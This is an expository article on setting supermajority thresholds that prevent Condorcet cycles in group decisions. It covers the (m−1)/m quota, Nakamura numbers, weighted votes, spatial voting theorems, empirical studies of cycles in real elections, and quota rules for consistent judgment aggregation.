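It can be hard to say how many options a vote involves. The 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union offered only two, so it could not have produced a cycle at any quota above half. Cycles would have been possible if voters had ranked remaining in the Union against several forms of leaving. With three forms of leaving, there would have been four options, and the safe threshold would have been more than three-quarters. Pongou and Tondji nevertheless suggest that the referendum should have required 80 per cent, because experts expected the result to affect immigration, trade, national security and living standards. They use a version of the formula for options that vary continuously along several dimensions, which assumes something about the shape of voters' preferences.

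### Amendments can deter a challenge without removing the cycle

Pongou and Tondji also argue that the formula sets a higher quota than necessary when a group votes in stages. In their procedure, a coalition that meets the quota can move to replace the status quo. Opponents may then propose an amendment, which defeats the motion if it also meets the quota. They call a status quo stable if every coalition that could replace it risks an amendment that would leave one of its members worse off than under the status quo.

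Condorcet's three voters, with the rankings abc, bca and cab, show how this works under simple majority. Suppose a is the status quo. Voters 2 and 3 both prefer c and could replace a with it. But voters 1 and 2 prefer b to c, so they could then amend the motion to b. Voter 3 prefers a to b, and so has reason not to start the move to c. By the same reasoning, b and c would also be stable if either were the status quo.

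Pongou and Tondji prove that a simple majority is enough for any number of options when voters have no ties in their rankings. When ties are possible, the quota must be more than half of the voters and more than (m − 2)/m of them, where m is the number of options. For 1,000 voters, this means 501 votes for up to four options, and 801 instead of 901 for ten.

A group that wants its ballots to identify an unbeaten option still needs the formula rather than these lower figures. Under the lower figures, the cycle in the example remains, and the group keeps whichever option it started with. That result also depends on voter 3 anticipating the amendment, which requires knowing how the others rank the options. If voter 3 doesn't foresee it, c replaces a and the amendment then replaces c with b, although two of the three voters prefer a to b.

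### When individual voters regain a veto

If there are at least as many options as voters, the formula requires unanimity, so every voter has a veto. With n voters and m options, the quota must exceed n − n/m. When m is at least n, n − n/m is at least n − 1, so the quota must be n.

With five voters, a quota of four is safe for three or four options. With five options, the voters might submit abcde, bcdea, cdeab, deabc and eabcd, which creates a cycle where every link has four of the five votes. The group must then raise the quota to five, which lets any one voter block any comparison. When there are more voters than options, a quota of n − 1 is always safe, and no single voter can block a decision.

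Could a cleverer rule avoid both cycles and vetoes on a long list? Mas-Colell and Sonnenschein (1972), Brown (1975), Blau and Deb (1977) and Blair and Pollak (1982), in *Acyclic Collective Choice Rules*, proved theorems that severely limit the possibilities. All four concern rules that accept any rankings and never produce a cycle. They differ in what else they require and in how much power they show that someone must have:

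| Theorem | Further conditions | Number of options | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mas-Colell and Sonnenschein | Unanimity, independence, positive responsiveness | Three or more | Someone has a veto on every pair |
| Brown | Unanimity | At least as many as voters | Someone belongs to every decisive coalition |
| Blau and Deb | Independence, neutrality, monotonicity | At least as many as voters | Someone has a veto on every pair |
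| Blair and Pollak | Unanimity, independence | More than voters | Someone has a veto on at least a critical number of pairs |

Neutrality means the rule treats all options alike, and monotonicity means extra support never hurts an option. Positive responsiveness is stronger than monotonicity. If the group ranks x equal to or above y, and one voter then moves in favour of x, the group must rank x above y.

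**Mas-Colell and Sonnenschein.** *Some new impossibility theorems* (Ferejohn and Grether, 1977) summarises Mas-Colell and Sonnenschein's theorem, which can produce a vetoer even when voters far outnumber options. Quota rules escape the theorem because they are not positively responsive. With ten voters and a quota of seven, a pair of options tied at five votes each stays unsettled at six to four, whereas positive responsiveness would require the sixth vote to settle it. The wide range of unsettled results under a high quota is what makes it possible to do without a vetoer. Two options are an exception, since simple majority then meets every condition of the theorem and gives nobody a veto in a group of three or more.

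The rotated rankings also explain Brown's theorem. Suppose that for every voter, some decisive coalition excludes that voter. Number the links in a cycle of n options from 1 to n, and let voter 1 support every link except the first, voter 2 every link except the second, and so on. The decisive coalition without voter 1 then unanimously supports the first link, the one without voter 2 supports the second, and so on, so the group preference forms a cycle. To prevent this, at least one voter must belong to every decisive coalition.

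That is slightly less than a full veto, because a rule can sometimes rank x above y even when the voters who prefer x are not a decisive coalition. In the seven-voter rule described by Bossert and Suzumura, for example, x beats y when the vote is five to two but not when it is six to one.

Blau and Deb's theorem assumes neutrality and monotonicity, which exclude such oddities and lead to a full veto. Holliday and Kelley give a form that covers groups of voters. If the voters split into at most m groups, at least one group has a veto, meaning that it can stop the rule from placing y above x whenever all its members prefer x. The members need not have a veto individually. *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections* (2020) gives the example of five candidates and five equal groups of voters. One of those groups must have a veto, and if all votes count equally, every group of that size has one.

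So the blocking power in the table for 1,000 voters also exists under other rules. Under any rule with equal votes that meets Blau and Deb's conditions, 200 of the 1,000 people can block a comparison among five options. A designer can't reduce this power by replacing the quota with another such rule.

*Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections* states the theorem differently, with a division into "at least" m groups, which can't be right. Ten voters could then form ten groups of one, and the theorem would imply that one of them has a veto even with only three options. But a quota of seven is safe in that case and gives nobody a veto.

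According to the same work, the theorem still holds if we require only that some option on the full list always be unbeaten, rather than ruling out all cycles. Tolerating cycles among options that lose anyway would therefore not allow a lower threshold.

Blair and Pollak's theorem does not assume neutrality or monotonicity, so the rule may treat some comparisons differently from others. For instance, it could give one member the final say between certain budgets and another the final say between certain sites. Spreading vetoes thinly in this way becomes harder as the number of options grows. Once there are more options than voters, at least one person can veto some critical number of pairs, which depends on how many voters and options there are. As the number of options increases without limit, the share of pairs that some one person can veto approaches 100 per cent.

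Holliday and Kelley conclude that a practical voting method for many voters and many candidates must weaken independence, because giving everyone a veto works only in small committees. Their conclusion is convincing for long lists, but for a short list and a large group, the quota rule keeps independence without giving anyone a veto, although it may leave many pairs unsettled.

### One quota for lists of every length

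Organisations often write a single threshold into their rules and apply it to every vote, however many options there are. But any threshold short of unanimity can leave every option beaten if the list is long enough. *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections* proves a general version of this point. It considers rules whose verdict on x and y doesn't change when other options are added or removed. Any such rule that is neutral and monotonic and always leaves an option unbeaten has a vetoer, even when the list is short.

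The proof starts with a list that has at least as many options as voters. By Blau and Deb's theorem, someone has a veto on that list. The result for each pair doesn't depend on the rest of the list, so that person must also have a veto on every shorter list.

A group can avoid this result by letting the quota rise with the number of options, but voters may then manipulate the outcome by proposing options that nobody wants. Suppose that 700 of 1,000 voters prefer a to b. With three options and a quota of 667, a beats b. If b's supporters add a fourth option, the quota rises to 751 and a no longer beats b, so b may survive.

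It is safer to limit the number of options in advance and set the quota for the longest list allowed. If the limit is five, the 1,000 voters use a quota of 801 even when they have only three options. They will fail to reach some decisions that a quota of 667 would have allowed, but nobody can change the threshold by adding an option. A group that finds 801 too high can lower the limit, perhaps by holding a preliminary round to shorten the list. That round needs its own rule, which will influence the final result.

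### What more stakeholders change

For a given number of options, the required share of votes hardly depends on the size of the group. With four options, the quota is eight for ten voters, 751 for 1,000 and 750,001 for a million. The share falls from 80 per cent to just over 75 per cent because rounding matters less in larger groups, but it always stays above 75 per cent.

Having more voters makes it easier to avoid individual vetoes. Four people choosing among four options need unanimity, whereas 1,000 people can decide without the agreement of as many as 249. But a large electorate does not prevent cycles if the threshold is too low.

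More stakeholders often bring more proposals. If each of 1,000 participants can submit one, there may be as many options as voters, and only unanimity is safe. If each proposal needs ten sponsors and each person may sponsor only one, there can be at most 100 proposals. With 100 proposals, the safe quota is 991, so ten people can block any comparison. Doubling the number of participants under the same rule could double the number of proposals, and ten people could still block. For blocking to become harder as the group grows, the group has to keep the number of options from growing as fast as the number of participants.

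It also matters whether the extra stakeholders have any real power. *Preference aggregation theory without acyclicity* (2011) states that, if a rule has no vetoer, its Nakamura number is at most one more than the size of its smallest decisive coalition. Suppose an organisation has 1,000 members but lets any four of its five directors decide. There are five possible groups of four directors, and no director belongs to all five, so cycles are possible with five options. The other 995 members make no difference to this limit, even if the organisation consults them all.

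### Stakeholders with unequal votes

If some stakeholders have more votes than others, as shareholders or member states may, the designer can apply the formula to the total number of votes. *Bounds for the Nakamura number* proves that this is always safe, because with W total votes and a quota of q, the Nakamura number is at least W/(W − q), rounded up.

The true Nakamura number may be higher than the formula gives. One of the paper's examples has 16 voters with 100 votes between them and a quota of 90. Ten voters have nine votes each, four have two and two have one. The formula gives 10, but the actual number is 11, so the rule is safe for ten options instead of nine.

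The gap can also hide a veto. Suppose three shareholders have 40, 30 and 30 votes, and a proposal needs 67. The largest shareholder has a veto, because the other two have only 60 votes together. *Bounds for the Nakamura number* notes that the number is infinite exactly when somebody has a veto, so this rule never produces a cycle, however many options there are. The formula gives only 4, which suggests that the rule is safe for up to three options. Anyone designing a weighted vote should therefore subtract the largest holder's votes from the total and check whether the rest reach the quota.

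Calculating the exact number is much harder. Even deciding whether two winning coalitions can have no members in common is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves every large case quickly. A designer who only wants to be sure that the threshold is high enough can use the bound instead. The bound becomes exact if enough voters with one vote each join and the quota stays the same share of the total.

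### Ballots that leave out comparisons

The formula assumes that the quota is a share of all voters. When there are too many options for everyone to compare, organisers may ask each participant about only a few pairs. If the quota is then a share of only the votes cast on each pair, no threshold is safe.

Suppose that 300 people each compare one pair out of three options:

| Voters | Pair they compare | Their answer |
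|---|---|---|
| 100 | a and b | All prefer a |
| 100 | b and c | All prefer b |
| 100 | c and a | All prefer c |

Everyone who voted on a link in the cycle supported it, so even a rule requiring unanimity among votes cast accepts all three links. If the quota counts all 300 people instead, each link has the support of only a third of them. This prevents the cycle, but because the ballots are so short, it also leaves every pair undecided.

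Asking more questions does not necessarily help. Suppose 100 people compare a with b and b with c, another 100 compare b with c and c with a, and the remaining 100 compare c with a and a with b. If everyone asked about a pair prefers a to b, b to c or c to a, each link in this cycle has 200 votes in favour and none against. If preferences are transitive, the organisers can work out each person's missing answer from the other two, which adds 100 votes against each link. The ballots then become Condorcet's three rankings. Each link has exactly two-thirds support, so a threshold of "more than two-thirds" blocks the cycle.

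Ties are less dangerous than missing comparisons. The usual threshold of more than (m − 1)/m still prevents cycles when voters rank every option but may place some level, as long as the quota counts only voters with a preference between the two options. A voter who supports one link of a cycle must oppose at least one other, because a complete ranking that goes down at one link has to go up at another to return to its starting point. Each voter therefore supports at most m − 1 links for every link they oppose. If every link passed the threshold, supporting votes would outnumber opposing votes by more than m − 1 to one on each link, and so across the whole cycle, which is impossible. The same threshold works when people rank only their favourites, if the count treats the options they leave blank as tied for last place.

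If organisers cannot obtain complete rankings, they can combine a quota of votes cast with a minimum level of participation on each pair. The product of the two shares must exceed (m − 1)/m. With three options, requiring 80 per cent of votes cast and 85 per cent participation guarantees the support of at least 68 per cent of all voters, just above the required two-thirds. With four options, the same participation would require more than 88 per cent of votes cast. If participation on some pair might be 75 per cent or lower, no quota of votes cast can rule out cycles among four options.

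## Judge whether a lower threshold is safe for the preferences at hand

The worst-case formula requires more than (m − 1)/m of the vote because it covers every possible set of rankings, including rotated ones that few real groups would submit. If voters' preferences have some structure, two-thirds or even a simple majority can be enough for a long list of options.

Preferences are simplest when the options lie on a single scale. Suppose the options are speed limits, and each voter has a favourite and likes other limits less the further they are above or below it. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that no other limit then beats the median voter's favourite under simple majority, however many limits are on the list. Caplin and Nalebuff (1991) point out in *Aggregation and Social Choice* that this result does not carry over to options that differ in more than one dimension.

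### Options that vary in several dimensions

A budget divided among three programmes has two dimensions, because the first two shares fix the third. With two or more dimensions, every option usually loses to some other option under simple majority. The exception is when voters' favourites balance almost perfectly around one point, which Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet’s paradox*, consider highly unlikely in a large national election.

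Greenberg (1979), in *Consistent Majority Rules over Compact Sets of Alternatives*, worked out how high the quota must be instead. His theorem makes two assumptions:

- The options form a compact, convex set. It has limits, includes its own boundary, and contains every mixture of any two of its options.
- Voters' preferences are continuous and convex. Small changes to an option make only small differences to a voter, and a voter who likes two options at least as much as a third also likes any mixture of the two at least as much as the third.

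With d dimensions, some option is unbeaten for every such set of preferences exactly when q > nd/(d + 1), so the quota must exceed half of the voters in one dimension, two-thirds in two and three-quarters in three. Dividing a budget among three programmes is a two-dimensional decision, so the quota must exceed two-thirds, even though there are infinitely many possible budgets. For less tangible decisions, Pongou and Tondji count the separate areas of life that the decision is likely to affect, and two areas count as one dimension if people's preferences about them are correlated. Pongou and Tondji count four dimensions in the 2016 referendum.

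Greenberg's theorem guarantees an unbeaten option only if the whole set of options is available, and it does not rule out cycles. Suppose 1,000 people are choosing a site for a park in a square town with corners A, B, C and D. No corner lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, so a voter with convex preferences can rank the corners in any order. The voters can therefore split into four groups of 250, with the rankings ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC. Then A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, each with 750 votes. Under a quota of 667, some site in the town is unbeaten, but it isn't a corner. If the council shortlists only the corners, every site on its list is beaten by another.

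If voters simply prefer whichever option is closer to their favourite, the guarantee is stronger, because the same quota rules out cycles on any menu. In two dimensions, the voters who prefer x to y are those whose favourites lie on x's side of the line halfway between x and y. With a quota above two-thirds, for any three links of a cycle, at least one voter supports all three, so the three half-planes overlap. By Helly's theorem, if every three of a finite number of convex regions in the plane share a point, then all of them share a point. A voter whose favourite was at that point would support every link of the cycle, which is impossible.

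### Three camps at the corners of a triangle

*Ideology and existence of 50%-majority equilibria in multidimensional spatial voting models* (Crès and Ünver, 2005) describes Greenberg's example of why the quota can't be lower. In two dimensions, the example amounts to three equal camps at the corners of a triangle. For instance, 300 voters might be dividing a budget among three programmes, with 100 wanting all the money to go to the first, 100 to the second and 100 to the third. Each voter prefers budgets closer to their ideal.

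Start with an equal three-way split. The first two camps would rather divide the money equally between their own two programmes, so that budget wins by 200 votes to 100. The same thing happens to every other budget:

- If the current budget lies inside the triangle, a move to the nearest point on any side brings it closer to the two camps at the ends of that side.
- If it lies on a side but not at a corner, a move to the nearest point on another side has the same effect.
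- If it lies at a corner, the other two camps prefer the nearest point on the opposite side.

No challenger gets more than 200 votes, because no move brings a budget closer to all three corners at once. With a quota of 200, every budget can be beaten, so the group keeps replacing one with another indefinitely. If the quota rises to 201, no budget can be replaced.

With d + 1 equal camps in d dimensions, d camps can always combine against the remaining one. Disputes over who gets what often have this form. If ten equal districts divide a grant and each cares only about its own share, nine can always gain by splitting the tenth district's money among themselves, so any division can lose by nine to one. Only a quota above nine-tenths prevents this, so a two-thirds threshold is too low.

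### Caplin and Nalebuff's 64 per cent rule

Nobody in the triangle example wants a compromise budget. Caplin and Nalebuff (1988), in *On 64%-Majority Rule*, showed that a 64 per cent majority eliminates all cycles, in any number of dimensions, if voters' attitudes are similar enough. Their result applies only under restrictions on both individual preferences and how those preferences are distributed.

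For any two options, a straight cut (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three) must separate the voters who prefer one from those who prefer the other. Preferences based on distance meet this condition. Voters' favourites must also fill a convex region, and their density must be concave, meaning that the density halfway between two points is at least the average of the densities at those points. The 1991 paper allows a wider family of distributions, including bell-shaped ones.

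The argument depends on the average voter, an imaginary person whose favourite is the mean of everyone's favourites. When a challenger runs against that option, the challenger's supporters all lie beyond a cut that has the average voter on the other side. The theorem limits how many people can be there. If voters are spread evenly over a convex region, the limit is

1 − (d/(d + 1))^d.

A triangle is the worst shape in two dimensions. A cut through its centre of gravity, parallel to one side, separates a small triangle at the tip that is two-thirds as tall as the whole. The small triangle has four-ninths of the area, which leaves five-ninths on the other side of the cut. In three dimensions the worst shape is a pyramid. Its tip is three-quarters as tall as the whole and has 27/64 of the volume, leaving 37/64.

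| Dimensions | Greenberg: quota must exceed | Limit for voters spread evenly over a convex region |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| 3 | 75% | 57.8% |
| 4 | 80% | 59.0% |
| 10 | 90.9% | 61.4% |
| No limit | Approaches 100% | Approaches 63.2% |

The last figure is 1 − 1/e, or about 63.2 per cent, and 64 per cent is that figure rounded up. If the density is concave but uneven, the limit for the average voter rises to the limit for d + 1 dimensions. For example, if the density of voters falls steadily from one end of a scale to the other, five-ninths of them lie on one side of the average. The ceiling is still 63.2 per cent.

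This argument guarantees an unbeaten option and also rules out cycles. If at least 64 per cent of voters prefer x to y, the average voter must be on their side of the cut and so also prefers x to y. A cycle of such majorities would therefore make the average voter's preferences circular, which is impossible. The guarantee holds for any set of options, including a shortlist of four corner sites, where the site closest to the average voter's favourite is unbeaten. The average voter is not a dictator, because the average depends on everyone's preferences and need not match any real person's.

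### How far the voters can depart from the assumptions

The three camps violate the condition on how voters are distributed because all the voters are at the corners. If 900 voters are spread evenly over the triangle, no challenger to the equal split can get more than 500 votes. If all 900 are in three camps at the corners, a challenger can get 600. Voters have the same kind of preferences in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the lack of voters between the corners.

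Partial departures from concavity do less damage. If 450 voters are spread evenly and the other 450 gather in the three camps, a challenger to the equal split can get at most 250 votes from the first group and 300 from the second. That total of 550 is 61 per cent, so a two-thirds quota is still safe. To show this in other cases, it is enough to find a central position such that no cut leaves two-thirds of the voters on the far side, even if the density isn't exactly concave.

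The theorem treats the electorate as a continuous spread of people, so it is only an approximation for a real group and can fail badly for a small one. If the favourites of three committee members do not lie on one line, any option can lose by two votes to one, however moderate the members are.

Crès and Ünver ask why constitutions and corporate charters rarely require much more than 70 per cent, although political platforms often cover dozens of issues. François Mitterrand's 1981 presidential platform had 110 proposals. Part of their answer is that ideology links positions on different issues. They cite Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal, who found that two dimensions explained between 80 and 95 per cent of the variation in votes in almost every United States Congress.

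They also prove that this bundling can remove the worst case. They place equal camps at the corners of a many-dimensional shape, then let candidates compete only within a few randomly selected dimensions. As the number of issues grows, the camps' positions within those few dimensions become almost symmetrical, and the average voter's favourite almost always survives a simple majority vote. The result is reassuring for parties competing on broad ideologies, but it doesn't help the ten districts, because someone can still propose taking money from any one of them. It also assumes that every way of bundling the issues is equally likely, which is questionable when politicians can influence the bundle.

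### Work out the min-max majority from ballots

You can use ballots from a trial vote or an earlier decision to measure how high the quota needed to be. The first step is to find, for each option, the largest number of votes that any other option gets against it. The smallest of these numbers is the min-max majority, which Crès and Ünver call the Simpson–Kramer approach. A quota one vote higher is the lowest that leaves some option unbeaten in those ballots.

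Suppose 100 voters submit these rankings: 30 abcd, 22 bcad, 20 cabd, 12 dcba, 8 dbac and 8 dacb. The table shows how many voters prefer each row's option to each column's option.

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | – | 58 | 46 | 72 |
| b | 42 | – | 60 | 72 |
| c | 54 | 40 | – | 72 |
| d | 28 | 28 | 28 | – |
| **Largest vote against** | **54** | **58** | **60** | **72** |

Simple majority produces a cycle, with a over b, b over c and c over a. The min-max majority is 54, so a quota of 55 leaves option a unbeaten, while the worst-case formula would require 76. At a two-thirds quota of 67, d loses to every other option, and a, b and c are all unbeaten. A quota of 55 is safe for these ballots and more decisive than two-thirds, since only a is unbeaten.

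The min-max majority shows when an unbeaten option exists, but cycles may remain among the other options. In a different group of 100, suppose 54 people rank d first and the rest rank it last, so d beats each of the others by 54 to 46. Suppose also that 34 voters rank the other options abc, 33 rank them bca and 33 rank them cab. Option d is unbeaten at any quota above half, but the cycle among a, b and c survives until the quota reaches 67. A cycle disappears once the quota exceeds the smallest majority in it, so a quota one vote above the largest of these smallest majorities excludes every cycle.

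Before the binding vote, the group should use a separate set of ballots to judge whether a lower threshold is safe. If it adjusts the quota to the ballots it is counting, a change in how people rank c and d can change the result between a and b, which violates independence.

### Look for rotated rankings

For three or four options, counting the ballots can show whether a cycle is possible, without the need for a full table of comparisons. Suppose three options form a cycle in which q of the n voters support each link. The supporters of any two links overlap in at least 2q − n voters, who must all hold the same ranking. With 1,000 voters and a quota of 600, at least 200 people must hold each of the three rotated rankings, so at least 200 people rank each option last. If fewer than 200 voters put some option last, the three options cannot form a cycle at that quota.

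The 24 possible rankings of four options fall into six families of four, each made up of one ranking and its rotations, such as abcd, bcda, cdab and dabc. With 1,000 voters and a quota of 667, at most 333 voters can fail to support each of the four links in a cycle, which allows at most 1,332 failures in total. Every voter fails to support at least one link, and only voters whose rankings belong to one particular family fail to support exactly one. Everyone else fails to support at least two, so a cycle is possible only if that family has at least 668 voters.

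A cycle of four therefore requires more than two-thirds of the voters to belong to one family, and a cycle of three cannot occur with a quota of 667. In the example with six different rankings, each ranking belongs to a different family, and the largest family has 30 of the 100 voters, so a quota of 67 is safe by a wide margin.

### What models with random rankings show

Much of the theoretical work on cycles uses a model called the impartial culture, in which each voter independently draws a ranking and every ranking is equally likely. Under this model, simple majority produces a cycle 8.8 per cent of the time with three options and a very large electorate. *The impartial culture maximizes the probability of majority cycles* (Tsetlin, Regenwetter and Grofman, 2003) reports that the figure falls to 5.6 per cent if rankings may include ties and every ranking is still equally likely.

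The model assumes that the population is evenly split on every pair, so small random differences decide each comparison. In a large sample, almost no pair comes near a two-thirds majority. The 8.8 per cent figure therefore applies to very narrow majorities and is a poor guide to the risk under a two-thirds rule.

Balasko and Crès (1997), in *The Probability of Condorcet Cycles and Super-Majority Rules*, studied supermajorities directly. Instead of drawing each voter's ranking separately, they consider every way of dividing an electorate among the m! possible rankings and treat all these divisions as equally likely. They conclude that cycles become rare once the threshold exceeds 53 per cent. If t is the threshold as a share of the vote, the probability of a cycle is at most

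m! × ((1 − t)/0.4714)^(m!).

MacIver, in *How likely are Condorcet cycles in supermajorities?*, objects that the conclusion fails for short lists. With three options and a 54 per cent threshold, the formula gives about 5.2, which is useless as an upper limit on a probability. His simulation found simple-majority cycles in about 6 per cent of three-option cases, and about a quarter of those survived at 54 per cent. The threshold had to be about 59 per cent for three options and 57 per cent for four to bring the risk below one in a thousand.

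At two-thirds, the formula gives useful limits for lists of four or more options. The probability of a cycle is at most about 0.6 per cent with four options and about one in ten million billion with five. However, Tovey (1997), in *Probabilities of preferences and cycles with super majority rules*, explains that cycles disappear for a "disappointing reason" as the number of options grows, because the group hardly ever has a preference at all. In Balasko and Crès's model, a two-thirds threshold settles about 42 per cent of pairs with three options, 10 per cent with four, and fewer than one in 5,000 with five. Tovey shows that under simple majority in the same model, the probability of a cycle approaches 100 per cent as the list grows.

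Tsetlin and colleagues prove that, for three options and very large samples, random rankings (the impartial culture) give the highest probability of simple-majority cycles among populations whose majority preferences are not already cyclic. They conjecture that the same is true for longer lists of options. With three options, if a non-cyclic population leans even slightly away from a tie on one of the three pairs, its probability of a cycle falls towards zero as the sample grows.

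The condition about the underlying population matters most for polarised groups. If the population consists of four equal camps with rotated rankings, a larger electorate only makes a cycle more certain, and the cycle passes a two-thirds threshold. Two opposed camps can't produce a cycle under a quota above half, because each pair of options is either settled as the larger camp prefers or left unsettled. A cycle needs at least three camps that disagree about which options are second-best as well as which is best.

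### How often cycles occur among real voters

Studies of real ballots usually count simple-majority cycles. Their figures give an upper bound on how often supermajority cycles occur, because any cycle with two-thirds support for every link is also a simple-majority cycle.

Barbaro and Kurella examined surveys from 253 national elections in 59 countries, with 424,413 respondents. Respondents rated up to nine parties or candidates on an 11-point scale, and the researchers turned the ratings into rankings. A cycle prevented any candidate from winning in only one of the 41 presidential elections, Peru's in 2011, and in none of the 212 parliamentary elections. The Peruvian cycle disappeared when the sample was weighted to correct for under-represented groups of voters. The researchers also checked every set of three parties or candidates, including those with no chance of winning, and found cycles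 in five of 8,099 sets, or 0.06 per cent.

These voters did not all agree on a single left–right scale. In 49 per cent of the elections, Barbaro and Kurella needed three dimensions to describe the ratings. Greenberg's theorem would then require more than three-quarters of the vote, yet a simple majority was almost always enough. One reason is that voters chose among only a few parties rather than every possible point between them. Another is that few voters ranked the party in the middle last.

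Some comparisons between parties in the 2017 Dutch election were very close. Among 938 respondents, the liberal party D66 led the conservative VVD by 342 to 327, and the VVD led the green party GroenLinks by 376 to 368. Only 50 respondents ranked GroenLinks first, the VVD second and D66 last, and the sample would have needed many more of them for a cycle to form by reversing these two results. By the overlap calculation, no cycle in that direction could have had more than 494 votes, or 53 per cent, behind every link. Fewer than 20 per cent of respondents put D66 last among the three, so a cycle at 60 per cent was impossible in either direction.

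Election ballots show a similar pattern. *BallotRank* (2026) reports that 536 of 538 ranked-choice elections in the United States had a Condorcet winner, a candidate who beats every other by simple majority. So did 1,056 of 1,070 local elections in Scotland. One exception was the 2022 election for a school director in Oakland, California, which *Ranked Choice Bedlam in a 2022 Oakland School Director Election* (2023) calls the first documented election without a Condorcet winner in which voters could rank all the candidates.

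Small samples of voters rarely produce cycles either, but they can misrepresent the population. Regenwetter, Adams and Grofman (2002), in *On the (Sample) Condorcet Efficiency of Majority Rule*, repeatedly drew random samples from eight election surveys in Germany, France and the United States. Fewer than 1 per cent of 20-person samples from the 1996 American survey had a cycle, but about 13 per cent gave the wrong winner. Of the three-person samples from the 1976 German survey, 2 per cent had a cycle and about 52 per cent gave the wrong winner. Even samples of 2,000 people from the German survey gave the correct winner only about 81 per cent of the time.

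For a randomly selected panel, this sampling error may be a better reason for a high threshold than avoiding cycles. If the population is evenly split between two options, the chance that at least 68 of 101 panel members will prefer the same option is below one in a thousand. Simple majority rule would then always produce a preference that the population doesn't have, unless some panel members were indifferent.

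National elections are a favourable test because parties compete on familiar issues and voters know roughly where they stand. Condorcet winners are less common in other kinds of decision. *BallotRank* also covers 22,309 polls from a free online voting service, of which only 73.6 per cent had one. Ties may explain some of the failures. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) separates ties from other failures in a collection of rankings that includes sports results and comparisons of cities. Overall, 86 per cent of cases had an option that beat all the others, and another 8 per cent had one that no other option beat. For the city rankings, the figures were 37 and 28 per cent, so about 35 per cent had no unbeaten option under simple majority. These figures do not show how many cycles would remain at two-thirds, but a group ranking options on many unrelated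 criteria should run a trial vote before relying on the record of national elections.

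## Set thresholds for separate and linked yes-or-no statements

When groups vote on the principles of a charter or the clauses of a policy, voters accept or reject each statement instead of ranking options. Theorists call the study of such votes judgment aggregation. The main danger, which resembles Condorcet's cycle, is that the group can accept statements that contradict one another even when every voter's views are consistent.

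Suppose that three trustees of a charity vote on three statements. Statement p is "we should fund the clinic", statement q is "we should fund the school", and the third is "not both p and q". (In this section, the letter q stands for a statement and not for the quota.)

| | p | q | Not both p and q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Voter 2 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Voter 3 | No | Yes | Yes |
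| **Votes in favour** | **2 of 3** | **2 of 3** | **2 of 3** |

Each trustee's answers are consistent, but the three statements cannot all be true. *Abstract Arrowian Aggregation* (Nehring and Puppe, 2010) traces this problem, called the discursive dilemma, to Kornhauser and Sager (1986) and Pettit (2001). A threshold of "at least two-thirds" accepts all three statements, which is a contradiction. A threshold of "more than two-thirds" requires all three votes, so it accepts none of the statements.

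### Limit the number of dissenters

Dietrich and List (2007), in *Judgment Aggregation by Quota Rules*, worked out which quotas prevent contradictions. In their model, every statement on the agenda comes with its opposite, and each voter accepts exactly one of the two. A quota rule accepts a statement when enough voters accept it, and the number required may differ between statements.

Their condition uses minimal inconsistent sets, whose statements cannot all be true together but can be if any one is removed. The trustees' three statements form such a set, and so does any statement together with its opposite. For each statement, the number of permitted dissenters is n minus the quota. That many people can reject the statement without preventing the group from accepting it. A quota rule is consistent exactly when the permitted dissenters add up to fewer than n in every minimal inconsistent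 set.

The proof is the same as for cycles, with statements in place of links. Every consistent voter rejects at least one statement in a contradictory set, so the group can accept the whole set only if the quotas permit at least n rejections in total.

With ten trustees, a quota of seven is safe because it permits three dissenting votes on each statement, or nine in total, while a quota of six is unsafe because it permits twelve. Since only the total matters, the trustees can also set unequal quotas. If they consider the school the riskier commitment, they could require nine votes for it and six for each of the other two statements, which again permits nine dissenting votes. They would also have to check the quotas for the opposites of these statements.

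If every statement has the same quota, that quota must be more than n(k − 1)/k to guarantee consistent results, where n is the number of voters and k is the number of statements in the largest minimal inconsistent set. A quota of more than two-thirds is therefore enough when no minimal inconsistent set has more than three statements. Dietrich and List derive the formula for rankings as a special case, where the statements are comparisons such as "a is better than b" and the largest minimal inconsistent set is a cycle through all the options.

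### Count the statements in the largest contradiction

A long list of clauses does not necessarily need a high quota. If fifty clauses are logically unconnected, the only contradictions are between a clause and its opposite, so k is two and a simple majority is safe. A much shorter list can need a higher quota. If the trustees vote on five projects and on the statement "we should not fund all five", the six statements form a minimal inconsistent set, so k is six and the quota must exceed five-sixths.

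Some limits are facts that the group cannot vote on. If the budget covers only two projects, a quota of more than two-thirds is enough to prevent the group from accepting three, however many are proposed. For example, ten trustees who each support at most two projects cast at most 20 votes, but three projects would need 21 votes at a quota of seven. *Aggregation of evaluations without unanimity* (Filmus, 2025) gives the general condition for rules that decide each item separately. If the group may accept at most w items, any w + 1 winning coalitions for different items must share a voter. With equal votes and a single quota, the quota must exceed w/(w + 1) of the voters.

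Adding a minimum to the maximum makes the problem much harder. For example, a group may have to elect at least one and at most two of three candidates. Nehring and Puppe prove that only a dictatorship can decide on each candidate separately, respect unanimous votes and never penalise a candidate for gaining support. Filmus drops the last two requirements, but the additional rules this allows are no more attractive. Some do the opposite of what one particular voter wants. Others meet both limits by fixing part of the result in advance, for example by always electing one named candidate and never electing another. A group with both limits should instead compare the candidates' totals, perhaps by electing the two with the most votes.

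### Affirming two statements but not their combination

A consistent set of decisions can still be hard to act on. Suppose that ten trustees use a quota of seven and vote as follows:

| Number of voters | p (clinic) | q (school) | Both p and q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | No | Yes | No |
| **Votes in favour** | **7** | **7** | **4** |

The group affirms p and affirms q, but it cannot affirm "both p and q", which has only four votes, or "not both", which has only six. A treasurer who reads the first two decisions would pay for both projects, although six of the ten trustees think the charity shouldn't fund both.

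The group's judgments are not deductively closed, meaning that the group does not accept every statement on its agenda that follows from the statements it has accepted. Dietrich and List give a condition for deductive closure too. When a set of premises implies a conclusion and every premise is needed, the conclusion's quota must be no higher than n minus the total number of dissenters permitted across the premises. That difference is the number of voters who are certain to accept every premise. Here it is 10 − 3 − 3 = 4, so "both p and q" would need a quota of four or less.

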